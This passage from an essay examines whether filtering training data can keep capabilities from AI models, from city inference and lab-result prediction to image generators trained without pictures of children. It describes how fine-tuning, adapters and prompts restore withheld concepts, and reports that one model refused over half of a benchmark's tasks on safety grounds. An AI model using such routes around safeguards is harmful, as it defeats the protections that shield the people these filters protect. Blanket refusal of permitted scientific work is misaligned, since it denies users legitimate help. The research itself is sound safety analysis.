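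No single example identifies the city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second usually leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third settles which one is right. The data contained enough distances to identify the city many times over, and the experiment tested whether the model would learn to combine them in training. When the researchers asked what city the code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It also chose a typical local dish over dishes from neighbouring countries with 57% probability. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

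The researchers found the same ability in other tasks. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition, even when the function was as unusual as adding 883. Models trained on the results of coin flips could usually tell a coin that landed heads 80% of the time from one that landed heads 70% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

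The models struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases relevant to safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. The task was also unrealistically easy because every document in the fine-tuning set was relevant to the puzzle. In pretraining, the hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

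The city experiment is also a limited test of filtering because the model already knew about Paris, including its location, country and food, and only had to discover that a new name referred to it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside a 12-billion-parameter model as it learned several such tasks. Fine-tuning often did little more than shift the model's internal activity in one fixed direction, and training such a shift directly produced the same inferences. They hypothesise that the shift leads to a concept the model already has. If so, a model with no concept of Paris would have nothing to be shifted towards, and the experiment would be better evidence about hiding names than about removing whole subjects from the training data. The effect was also fragile. For cities and functions, an adapter on a single layer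 produced it, but adapters spread over all the layers produced almost none of it.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) obtained similarly uneven results with a newer model in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, then showed it sample answers and asked for its name. It reliably recognised Pangolin, which always answers in German, but not the chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers. The third chatbot uses mostly words that begin with vowels, and seeing answers in that style made GPT-4o less likely to name it.

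### What stronger reasoning can replace

These experiments tested what older models could infer without writing out their reasoning. Current models can reason at length and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A filter would be a weak way to withhold a theorem from such a model. Even if the developer removed every text that stated or proved the theorem, the model could still derive it from the axioms and methods in the remaining data.

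Unlike theorems, most facts are contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise and general principles alone do not determine them. Examples include the melting point of a compound, the outcome of an election and the setting at which a particular machine jams. This suggests that developers can use filtering to withhold contingent knowledge, but not knowledge that follows from principles the model has learned. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

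The simplest evidence that some withheld facts can't be worked out from the remaining data comes from models trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several of them on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events became harder for each model to predict starting around the date its training data ended. Knowledge of the nineteenth century, however complete, isn't enough to work out who will win an election in the twentieth. But history is an easy case, and part of the difficulty may come from new words rather than new facts.

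Laboratory science is a harder test, because physical laws do constrain the results. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave twelve recent models the details of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the samples by a measured outcome. The models could search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. The score is a rank correlation, which for n samples without ties is

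1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a sample's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On experiments from published papers, whose results the models were not allowed to look up, the best average was 0.478, from Claude Opus 5.5, which refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.43 with moderate reasoning effort. At maximum effort it took nearly five times as long and did no better.

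The clearest comparison comes from unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have seen. In one series, chemists dissolved the same lithium salt in different solvents. All the models ranked the solutions almost perfectly by how well they conducted electricity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked solutions from the same series by the range of voltages they could withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07, which is no better than guessing. Conductivity probably follows from familiar features of the solvents, such as how easily they flow, while the voltage range depends on reactions that are hard to predict without measuring them. The conductivity ranking covered only ten solutions and the voltage ranking only eight, so the comparison illustrates this difference more than it proves it.

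Both results count against a sharp line between derivable and contingent facts. Conductivity is a measured quantity, but the models could nearly work it out without the measurement. Across all the unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen configurations that Tu and colleagues tested did significantly better than chance. In the city experiment, a model recovered the location of Paris, a contingent fact, from the distances. Whether a model can recover a missing fact depends on how closely the kept data constrain it, either through a general law or through other facts that depend on it. Removing a table of measurements therefore withholds very little if the data still include a formula that predicts them.

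More reasoning does not always make up for a missing measurement. In the weaker attempts that Tu and colleagues examined, the models typically simulated something easy to calculate that did not determine the result. Their rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33), apparently because the models relied on the same rules of thumb. So a user without a laboratory cannot safely check one model's guess by asking another.

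A theoretical argument leads to a similar conclusion. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) holds that scientific discoveries are neither arbitrary facts nor simple deductions, and that scientists often reach them by plausible guessing. True and false guesses lie close together, so a model that produces more discoveries may also produce more falsehoods. On this view, a strong model might rebuild part of a filtered subject as a list of candidates, some of them wrong. Such a list would be much more useful to someone who can run the experiments to test it.

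It is still conjecture that a strong model could work out the filtered material from the rest of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not built to compete with the best models of their size. Tu and colleagues tested models whose training data had not been filtered to remove the sciences in question. Combining the two results doesn't settle the question, because a model trained without a subject may also lack the principles it would need to reason from.

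A filter can withhold hands-on know-how, such as recognising by eye that a cell culture is going wrong, only where people have written it down. Such know-how is often considered the safest kind to rely on because a model cannot derive it from a textbook, but unfiltered models also lack the part that nobody has written down. The written part, found in laboratory protocols, forum posts and troubleshooting guides, is contingent and detailed, which should make it a good target for filtering. But it is also likely to appear in harmless documents, because people who grow cells for ordinary research run into the same problems.

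## How much a prompt, a document or an adapter can supply

Premise 3 is that the capability can't be added cheaply after release. Whether this holds should depend on how much information the model is missing and how much of it a prompt, a document or an adapter can carry. Both amounts can be roughly measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when either answer is equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so a random six-digit code contains about 20 bits.

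### What a definition can restore

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a prompt can undo even the perfect removal of knowledge from a model. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Its developer then removes everything about tigers. The model still has the concepts of a cat, stripes and size, so a user can define a tiger in one phrase and then ask about it. Removing stripes as well would make this harder, but it would also damage what the model knows about zebras.

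Shumailov and colleagues express the general claim roughly as

M(x) ≈ M′(c + x)

Here M is the original model, M′ is the model without the unwanted knowledge, x is a question about the missing subject, and c is context the user adds. M′ can be a model that never trained on the subject, which is the best result any removal method could achieve. The researchers therefore conclude that removal alone cannot control what a model produces. They think developers also have to screen prompts and answers, although they expect screening to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

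The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and how much it proves depends on the length of c. Six features can be present or absent in 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so singling out the tiger takes at most 6 bits. A procedure with hundreds of contingent details needs a much longer c, and someone has to know or find those details. The argument also assumes that the model learned all the parts from the kept data. If that data left out stripes too, the user has to explain them, along with anything else the explanation relies on that the model hasn't learned.

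### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, is a good test of a longer context because it has almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues built the Machine Translation from One Book benchmark, in which a model has to translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book and a few other materials. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the versions that researchers put into prompts. The medium-length version has about 50,000 tokens and contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and a complete word list. The benchmark also provides 375 Kalamang sentences with their translations.

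A 50,000-token extract contains little information for its length. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The extract therefore holds at most about 830,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes, and probably far less, since much of any text is predictable.

The book gives a model enough Kalamang to be useful. In the original tests, the best models translated Kalamang fairly well, but not as well as a person who had learned it from the same materials. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. These models already knew English and had seen translations between many other languages, so the book only had to supply the words and patterns of Kalamang.

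*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separates the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences and finds that nearly all the benefit comes from the examples. This fits the pretraining experiments in which a small share of paired passages accounted for most of a model's ability to translate. The length of a document is therefore a poor guide to how much capability it restores, and a user with a thorough explanation of a task but no worked examples may gain little.

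### Computer code for a model from 1930

A model trained only on old text lacks a whole field instead of one language. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. To test whether a prompt could make up for the missing field, they showed example Python functions to such pairs of models at several sizes and asked for new ones. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

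The old-text models did far worse than their twins. They improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions, although the prompt had supplied the rest of the code.

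The missing computer code may not explain the whole gap. The old texts came from scans, and in a separate experiment, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. But the old-text model performed similarly to its twin on basic tests of language and arithmetic, so poor transcription is unlikely to be the main reason it couldn't program.

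Fine-tuning seems to have helped much more than examples in the prompt. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* describes training the old-text model on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. The model then solved 4.48% of 446 real programming tasks, compared with 5.75% for the modern twin after the same training. With margins of error of 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, respectively, the two ranges overlap. But both models are poor programmers by current standards, and a test on which both score so low cannot show how far apart they would be on easier tasks.

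Those 100,000 records exist only because other models could already program. Someone trying to restore a dangerous skill would have such records only if other people or models had the skill and their use of it was recorded.

### A painter's style from a few pictures

An artist's style is much smaller than a field like programming, and it is hard to put into words. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an image generator needs to have seen paintings to imitate a painter. They filtered a large collection of captioned photographs, first by words in the captions and then by how closely each picture matched terms such as "painting" and "sketch", which left 9.1 million pictures. One of the researchers inspected samples of 10,000 pictures by hand and found artwork in 315 before filtering and in 71 afterwards. None of those 71 contained a painting.

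The researchers trained the generator's image components from scratch, almost entirely on this collection. The component that processes prompts had been trained only on text, which may have included descriptions of cubism but no images of it. They then chose 17 artists and trained a LoRA adapter for each on 9 to 50 paintings, about 22 on average.

For the user study, they recruited 88 people online and kept the answers of the 42 who passed a check, 2,242 answers in all. Participants looked at three pictures by an artist and chose which of two others better matched the style. The comparison was with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator trained on 600 million images, many of them artworks:

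- When Stable Diffusion had only the artist's name to go on, participants preferred the photograph-trained model with its adapter 76.2% of the time.
- When Stable Diffusion also had an adapter, the two did about equally well.
- When Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training, participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time.

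Methods that add no training worked much less well on the photograph-trained model than on Stable Diffusion. On an automatic measure of style, StyleAligned scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph-trained model, while the adapter scored 0.34. The researchers also tried to teach each model a new prompt word for Van Gogh's style without changing any weights. This worked on Stable Diffusion but not on the photograph-trained model, which had not learned the style the word was meant to refer to. Even a small adapter can add what is missing. In one test, adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, matched the artists' styles better than adapters of rank 64. The filter therefore limited people who could only type a prompt or attach a picture, but it hardly hindered anyone who could train an adapter.

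Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had most influenced some of the results. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's small training set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top five were ordinary photographs. The researchers conclude that natural images may already contain the foundations of visual style, and that restricting training data may therefore not be enough to protect artists. The conclusion about natural images is tentative, because the influence estimates are approximate and photographers also make stylistic choices, such as lighting and composition. The conclusion about protecting artists has stronger support, because the adapters worked wherever the style came from.

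The painter Alan Kenny let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works. He said people who knew his paintings would mistake some of the results for his own, and he recognised his way of shading landscapes. But he found the pictures weak in composition, which he plans meticulously. The adapter had apparently learned the look of his surfaces better than his planning.

People already make such adapters in large numbers. In May 2025, the website Civitai hosted more than 225,000 small add-ons for image models, 97% of them LoRA adapters. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) reports that 10 to 20 images are enough to teach a generator a style or subject. The adapters trained for that study had about six million weights each.

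### How much an adapter can hold

Researchers have estimated how many bits a language model can store in each weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did it with invented biographies. Each gave a person's gender, date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer, chosen at random from fixed lists, so the number of possible biographies, leaving out the name, was

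2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

Each biography contains 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible combinations of facts. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight when each biography appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times. They could also use the stored facts to answer questions, not just recite them.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used strings of random tokens instead. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If writing down a string takes H bits without the model and L bits using its predictions, the model has stored H − L bits of it. By this method, models like GPT stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure can vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026)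 adapts the method to random labels and gets about 0.8 bits per weight.

These figures are for whole models. An adapter might hold less per weight, because it can act only through a network that stays fixed. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* using random strings of 704 bits each. LoRA adapters on a small model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight, compared with 3.95 for training the whole model. Adapters on two ordinary language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored between 2.0 and 2.5. These are lower bounds, because the amounts were still rising when training stopped.

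At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with ten million weights can hold

10,000,000 × 2 = 20,000,000 bits = 2.5 megabytes

At 50 bits per fact, this adapter could hold 400,000 facts. That is a generous allowance, since 50 bits would cover all six details in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Adapters for the largest models have far more weights, so an attacker is unlikely to run out of room and would find it much harder to collect 400,000 relevant and correct facts.

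Getting the facts into the adapter also takes training. Allen-Zhu and Li's example biography has about 50 words, so 400,000 biographies of that length would total 20 million words. Showing each one to the model 1,000 times would mean training on 20 billion words, which is a substantial amount. Adapters may need fewer repetitions. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, among ordinary training examples and trained an adapter on the whole set three times. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

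An adapter's capacity to store information is also weak evidence that the model can use it. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to an untrained network with random weights. Once they let training adjust the scale of the network's output, these adapters stored slightly more than similar ones on a pretrained model. But a network that has not learned English cannot answer questions from a chemistry textbook, however many of its pages the adapter has memorised. What the original model learned from the kept data therefore matters more than the adapter's capacity.

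### What adapters learn in practice

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether LoRA, a type of adapter, can match full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in some tests and about 20 billion tokens of text in others, and found that LoRA learned less. According to Hugging Face's summary, *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute if it is set up correctly.

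Tan and colleagues' measurements help reconcile the two. Their largest adapter stored 86% as much per weight as full fine-tuning, so such an adapter should keep up with full fine-tuning until the data contain more new information than it can hold. Twenty billion tokens could easily contain more than a few megabytes of new information, while a few dozen paintings or a few hundred documents probably would not. Rank-1 adapters, and adapters attached only to the parts of the network that relate words to one another, stored 40 to 50% less per weight than full fine-tuning. An attempt to restore a capability may therefore fail simply because it used the wrong kind of adapter.

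How much an adapter learns also depends on the form of its training data. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on recent research papers and had another model grade their answers to questions about the contents. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the average grade was 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers about it. A mixture of the original, summaries, rewritten versions and questions raised it to 6.8. An AI model wrote all of this extra material, so preparing it took little human labour, though it did require having the papers.

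Back and colleagues also compared adapters with prompts, using an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens. The list fit easily in a prompt, but the model looked up numbers less reliably at that length. A single adapter trained on the whole list ran out of capacity. Several small adapters with the same total number of weights, each trained on one part of the list, stayed accurate as long as the researchers always selected the right one. In a separate test on the research papers, much of this advantage disappeared when the adapter was selected automatically.

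Some training methods cannot supply missing facts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Tan and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning by hiding two-digit codes in the training set. Fine-tuning on the correct answers stored 92% of the information in the codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and training had almost no correct answers to reinforce. On three-digit addition, which the original model already got right 77% of the time, both methods raised accuracy to about 94%. Someone who can only tell good answers from bad ones can therefore improve a skill the model partly has, but needs a source for facts it lacks.

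### An order to test

These results suggest that a user has to supply more to restore some withheld capabilities than others. The order, from least to most, is roughly as follows.

| What is missing | What the user has to supply | Cheapest route likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | Tens of bits | A sentence in the prompt |
| A style or likeness | A few to a few dozen pictures | A small adapter |
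| A combination of known parts | A description or example of how they fit together | A prompt, a partly finished picture or a small adapter |
| A body of knowledge | Thousands of connected facts | Documents for single questions, fine-tuning for the whole subject |
| A practised skill | Many worked examples, often with feedback | Extensive fine-tuning |

A single fact, such as where somebody works, is the least promising thing to withhold, because a web search can supply it. A particular person's likeness should be similar to a painter's style, since a few photographs show what a description leaves out. Combinations of things the model already knows are the hardest to judge. Three words are enough to define a tiger for a model that knows cats, but other combinations depend on details that are hard to describe, and a model may know all the parts and still fail to combine them convincingly.

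How much of a body of knowledge a prompt, document or adapter can supply depends largely on whether the user wants one answer or general competence. Open-book biology tests measure whether the model can find an answer in a passage somebody else has chosen. A user who doesn't know which passage to look for needs general competence. Of the five, a practised skill should be the hardest to restore, judging by the old-text model's attempts at programming. But fine-tuning on enough recorded practice brought even that model close to its twin.

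The order depends on the missing material being equally easy to find in every case, which is rare. Anyone can download thousands of published genomes in an afternoon, but a single unpublished measurement may be impossible to get.

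## Sexual imagery: a capability assembled from permitted parts

An image generator trained on pictures of tapirs and pictures of bicycles can often draw a tapir on a bicycle, even if its training data never showed one. Users value this ability to combine concepts, but it makes some images very hard to withhold by filtering. US law defines child sexual abuse material as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. As Creţu and colleagues point out, a model can learn each of the two parts of this definition from pictures that don't contain the other. A developer who removes every illegal image but keeps family photographs and legal pornography may still produce a model that can generate abuse imagery.

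Training pictures that show both children and sexual conduct are illegal. If a developer removes only these, the model can still learn each concept from the pictures that show just one of them. To keep the model from learning one of the concepts, the developer has to remove every picture of children or every picture of sexual conduct. Either choice removes a whole subject that is mostly legal.

Which set to remove depends on the abuse the developer wants to prevent. A model trained without images of children could still produce sexual images of an adult who did not consent to them. Removing sexual imagery addresses both this abuse and the sexual depiction of children, but "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18", and many users want legal sexual images.

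### What developers have removed

The broadest option is to remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI did this for one version of an early image generator, to limit misuse if it released the weights (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021, *GLIDE*). According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers could not get this model to draw people, whether or not the request was harmful. A broad enough filter can therefore stop users who only type prompts. But Creţu and colleagues consider a generator that cannot draw people far less general than any existing commercial or open model.

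For DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the training data but kept images of people. To check the filter, it trained one version of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when asked for it, but it also generated fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered one generated almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

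To reweight the remaining images and correct this imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each one a weight of

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered data, so its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Reweighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions to within 1% of their original values. But reweighting only makes the remaining images count for more, so it cannot restore what the model would have learned from the removed ones.

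An early version of the next model, DALL·E 3, could still generate sexual content, even though OpenAI had tried to filter the most explicit images from its training data. The company also relied on other defences, including refusals, prompt screening and a classifier that checks finished pictures.

Stability AI could not rely on such defences, because it released its models' weights. In November 2022 it removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not include both children and "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise explicit) content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied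 that users could add sexual content back by fine-tuning.

He concedes in his reply that the filter set a default that anyone with the weights could still change. The filter was also incomplete. The developers had removed only images automatically scored as likely to be explicit, and Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which models trained on the filtered data still produced explicit pictures.

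Users also found that Stable Diffusion 2 was worse at imitating certain artists and drawing celebrities. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports Mostaque's explanation that the company had replaced the component that interprets prompts with one trained on data containing fewer artists and celebrities. He said the company had not filtered out the artists. Developers usually build an image generator from several separately trained components, so filtering the data for one does not control what the others have learned.

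A year later, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned images that had been used to train earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so nobody had to look at the pictures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images, while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000 and adds that the search covered only part of the dataset. Fingerprints also cannot find images that nobody has reported before.

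LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline, but an open dataset like this is difficult to clean or recall because no central body hosts the pictures. A thousand images among 5.8 billion is about one in six million, but the Stanford group thought it likely that the images helped models produce harmful pictures and reinforced the abuse of victims who appeared in the data several times (Fortune, 2023). Developers have good reason to remove such images whatever the effect on capability, because keeping them is illegal and harms the people in them. However, removing them does not stop a model from combining the two concepts.

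Child-safety organisations have therefore asked for a broader filter. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two non-profits, recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies pledged in 2024 to follow their recommendations. At the time, nobody had tested whether such a filter works.

### Finding every child in a dataset

Creţu and colleagues ran that test. They removed images of children rather than sexual images because age is the less ambiguous criterion. They counted paintings of children and photographs that show only part of a child, since a model can learn from those too.

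They began by comparing more than 20 ways of detecting children in two collections of captioned web pictures. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face has 34 million that each contain a human face. They scored the methods on 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face. For each kind of information the methods used, the table shows the method that found the most children.

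| Dataset | Information used | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Flagged pictures that show a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

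Captions did poorly alone because they often don't mention the child, but combining them with the picture-based methods helped find some children those methods missed. On CC3M, adding captions found another 6% of the children but more than tripled the share of other pictures wrongly flagged. Simple keyword searches cause some of these mistakes. For example, a search for "brat" flags every caption that contains "celebration".

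Even the best method would leave millions of pictures of children in a commercial dataset. If 7% of two billion pictures show children, as in CC3M, a filter that finds 93.9% of them misses about 8.5 million. Labelling all two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Using many processors at once shortens this but adds to the cost. The most accurate method would have taken about 33 years and $23,400 for LAION-Face, so the researchers used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the pictures of children.

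Their filters removed about 27% of each dataset. They estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M (about 0.6% of the pictures left) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2%).

### What the filter achieved

The researchers then trained image generators with and without the filter, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They could not legally or ethically test whether the models produced abuse imagery, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change a person's appearance and may make it harder to recognise that the person is a child. The filter removed images of children but left glasses in the data, so the filtered model had to combine a concept mostly missing from its training data with one that was still there.

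People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident. The researchers used the security game described earlier to calculate how many tries an attacker needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attacker needed 12 tries against the filtered CC3M model and 9 against the filtered LAION-Face model when using prompts the researchers had written. An automated search for better prompts reduced these to 9 and 7. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 23%, and nine to about 30%. The filter lowered the raters' average confidence by more than two points on a seven-point scale, but the attacker needed only a few more tries than with an unfiltered model. Each picture takes seconds to produce on a suitable processor, so the extra tries add a trivial delay.

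Creţu and colleagues infer from the lower figures for LAION-Face that filtering will do even less in models trained on billions of pictures. This is plausible, since a filter will miss more children in a bigger dataset, and the model trained on it will be more capable. But their LAION-Face filter missed about twice the share of children that their CC3M filter did, which may explain some of the difference.

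The filtered models also drew older-looking children, a change that the number of tries does not measure. The children in their successful pictures had an average apparent age of about 15, about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. One likely reason is that detectors more easily miss older teenagers, who resemble adults. Some raters may also have mistaken young adults for teenagers, in which case the filter worked somewhat better than the number of tries suggests.

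A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless pictures from the removed category undid most of this effect. The attacker then needed one more try than with the unfiltered model on CC3M, and no extra tries on LAION-Face. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years. This is why Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave no protection for open models.

### A perfect filter

These filters missed thousands of children, so better detection might help. The researchers also had not filtered the training data of the models' ready-made components, including the one that processes prompts. To test what a perfect filter would achieve, they needed a concept that no part of a model could have been trained on. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained.

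Prompts alone never produced a picture of the character Sprigatito, though the researchers tried its name and 20 written descriptions, repeating each description five times. After fine-tuning on a small collection of pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts, by one researcher's count. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "small cat", which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The model learned the character again but could not reliably add glasses until the researchers fine-tuned more of its components. It then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

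This experiment supports perfect filtering for closed models and counts against it for open ones. It also limits the argument that a user can restore a missing concept by defining it in words. The model could already draw cats, but 20 descriptions did not get it to produce this particular cat. A short definition may be enough for a model to answer questions about tigers but not enough for it to draw a specific character.

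But removing one cartoon character from the training data leaves a much smaller gap than removing all human children. A model trained without images of children would also miss what it could have learned from them about related subjects, and might need more fine-tuning to catch up. However, it would still have seen adults, who resemble children much more than a generic cat resembles a specific Pokémon.

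### What else the filter changes

Pictures of children also show parents, toys, schools and parks, so removing them affects other concepts. Creţu and colleagues tested "woman", "mother" and "playground" by prompting each model 50 times with each word alone. The filtered LAION-Face model did worse on "playground". Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are probably mostly children's, so the filter removed most of those pictures. The CC3M model did not have this problem, because more than half of that dataset's pictures contain no people and plenty of empty playgrounds remained.

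The word "mother" became slightly easier, perhaps because the remaining pictures showed mothers without children, which made the concept simpler to learn. But both filtered models drew mothers who looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model was also more likely to draw women and mothers in the style of a painting. A standard measure of overall image quality barely reflected these effects and changed significantly in only two comparisons.

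False alarms do not explain all of these effects. When the researchers switched to detectors that flagged fewer harmless pictures, two of the problems on LAION-Face disappeared, but new ones appeared on CC3M, where playgrounds became harder for the model to draw and mothers looked more stylised. The researchers expect larger datasets to make the missing concepts easier to draw again, but not to correct how the model depicts them. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the data stays skewed towards older mothers however many pictures remain.

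### How far the proxy can be trusted

A picture of a child wearing glasses is much simpler than most abuse imagery, since it shows a face and any visible body is clothed. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to add glasses may not be able to produce the more complex images, and that they cannot legally test this. If the real task is harder, their figures understate how much a filter helps. A more demanding proxy might require models trained on far more data, because the unfiltered model must be able to draw it.

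The experiment also tests only one of the two possible filters, the one that removes children and keeps the other concept. Removing sexual images instead, as Stability AI did, may give a different result, because a model cannot infer many of the bodies and poses in those images from clothed people as easily as it can infer a child's face from an adult's. The findings on Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that imperfect filters for sexual images also fail, but they come from a different kind of test.

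The argument for filtering anyway is strongest for closed models, where it can work alongside other defences. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 60% of tries with an unfiltered model and 23% with a filtered one. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the filter raises the number of tries needed from 4 to 12, which hardly matters. If the developer also screens finished pictures and blocks 94% of the forbidden ones, and the two defences work independently, the filter raises the number from 82 to 216. A patient person could still make that many tries, but each blocked picture gives the developer a chance to notice the account.

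Filtering also reduces accidents. OpenAI warned that a model trained on explicit images might return them in response to innocent requests, and preventing this helps ordinary users even if an attacker can undo the filtering. Better detection may also still limit what people can produce by prompting alone. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a filter might not have to find every child if a model needs some minimum number of pictures to learn the concept. They propose finding out which pictures contribute most to the capability, since a child in the far background may teach the model very little.

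But a delay that would discourage a casual user may not deter the people developers most want to stop. Creţu and colleagues note that these people already break the law, share resources and may be willing to wait days for a result.

### When the user supplies the person

In many cases the abuse depends on who is in the picture. Sexual images of a classmate or colleague harm that person because other people recognise who is shown. Filtering cannot withhold the likeness of someone who does not appear in the training data, because the user supplies it.

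An editing tool needs no training pictures of the person being edited. In inpainting, the model fills the area the user marks, based on what it learned about people in general, and an unmarked face stays as it was. Removing every picture of a particular person from the training data would therefore not prevent these edits.

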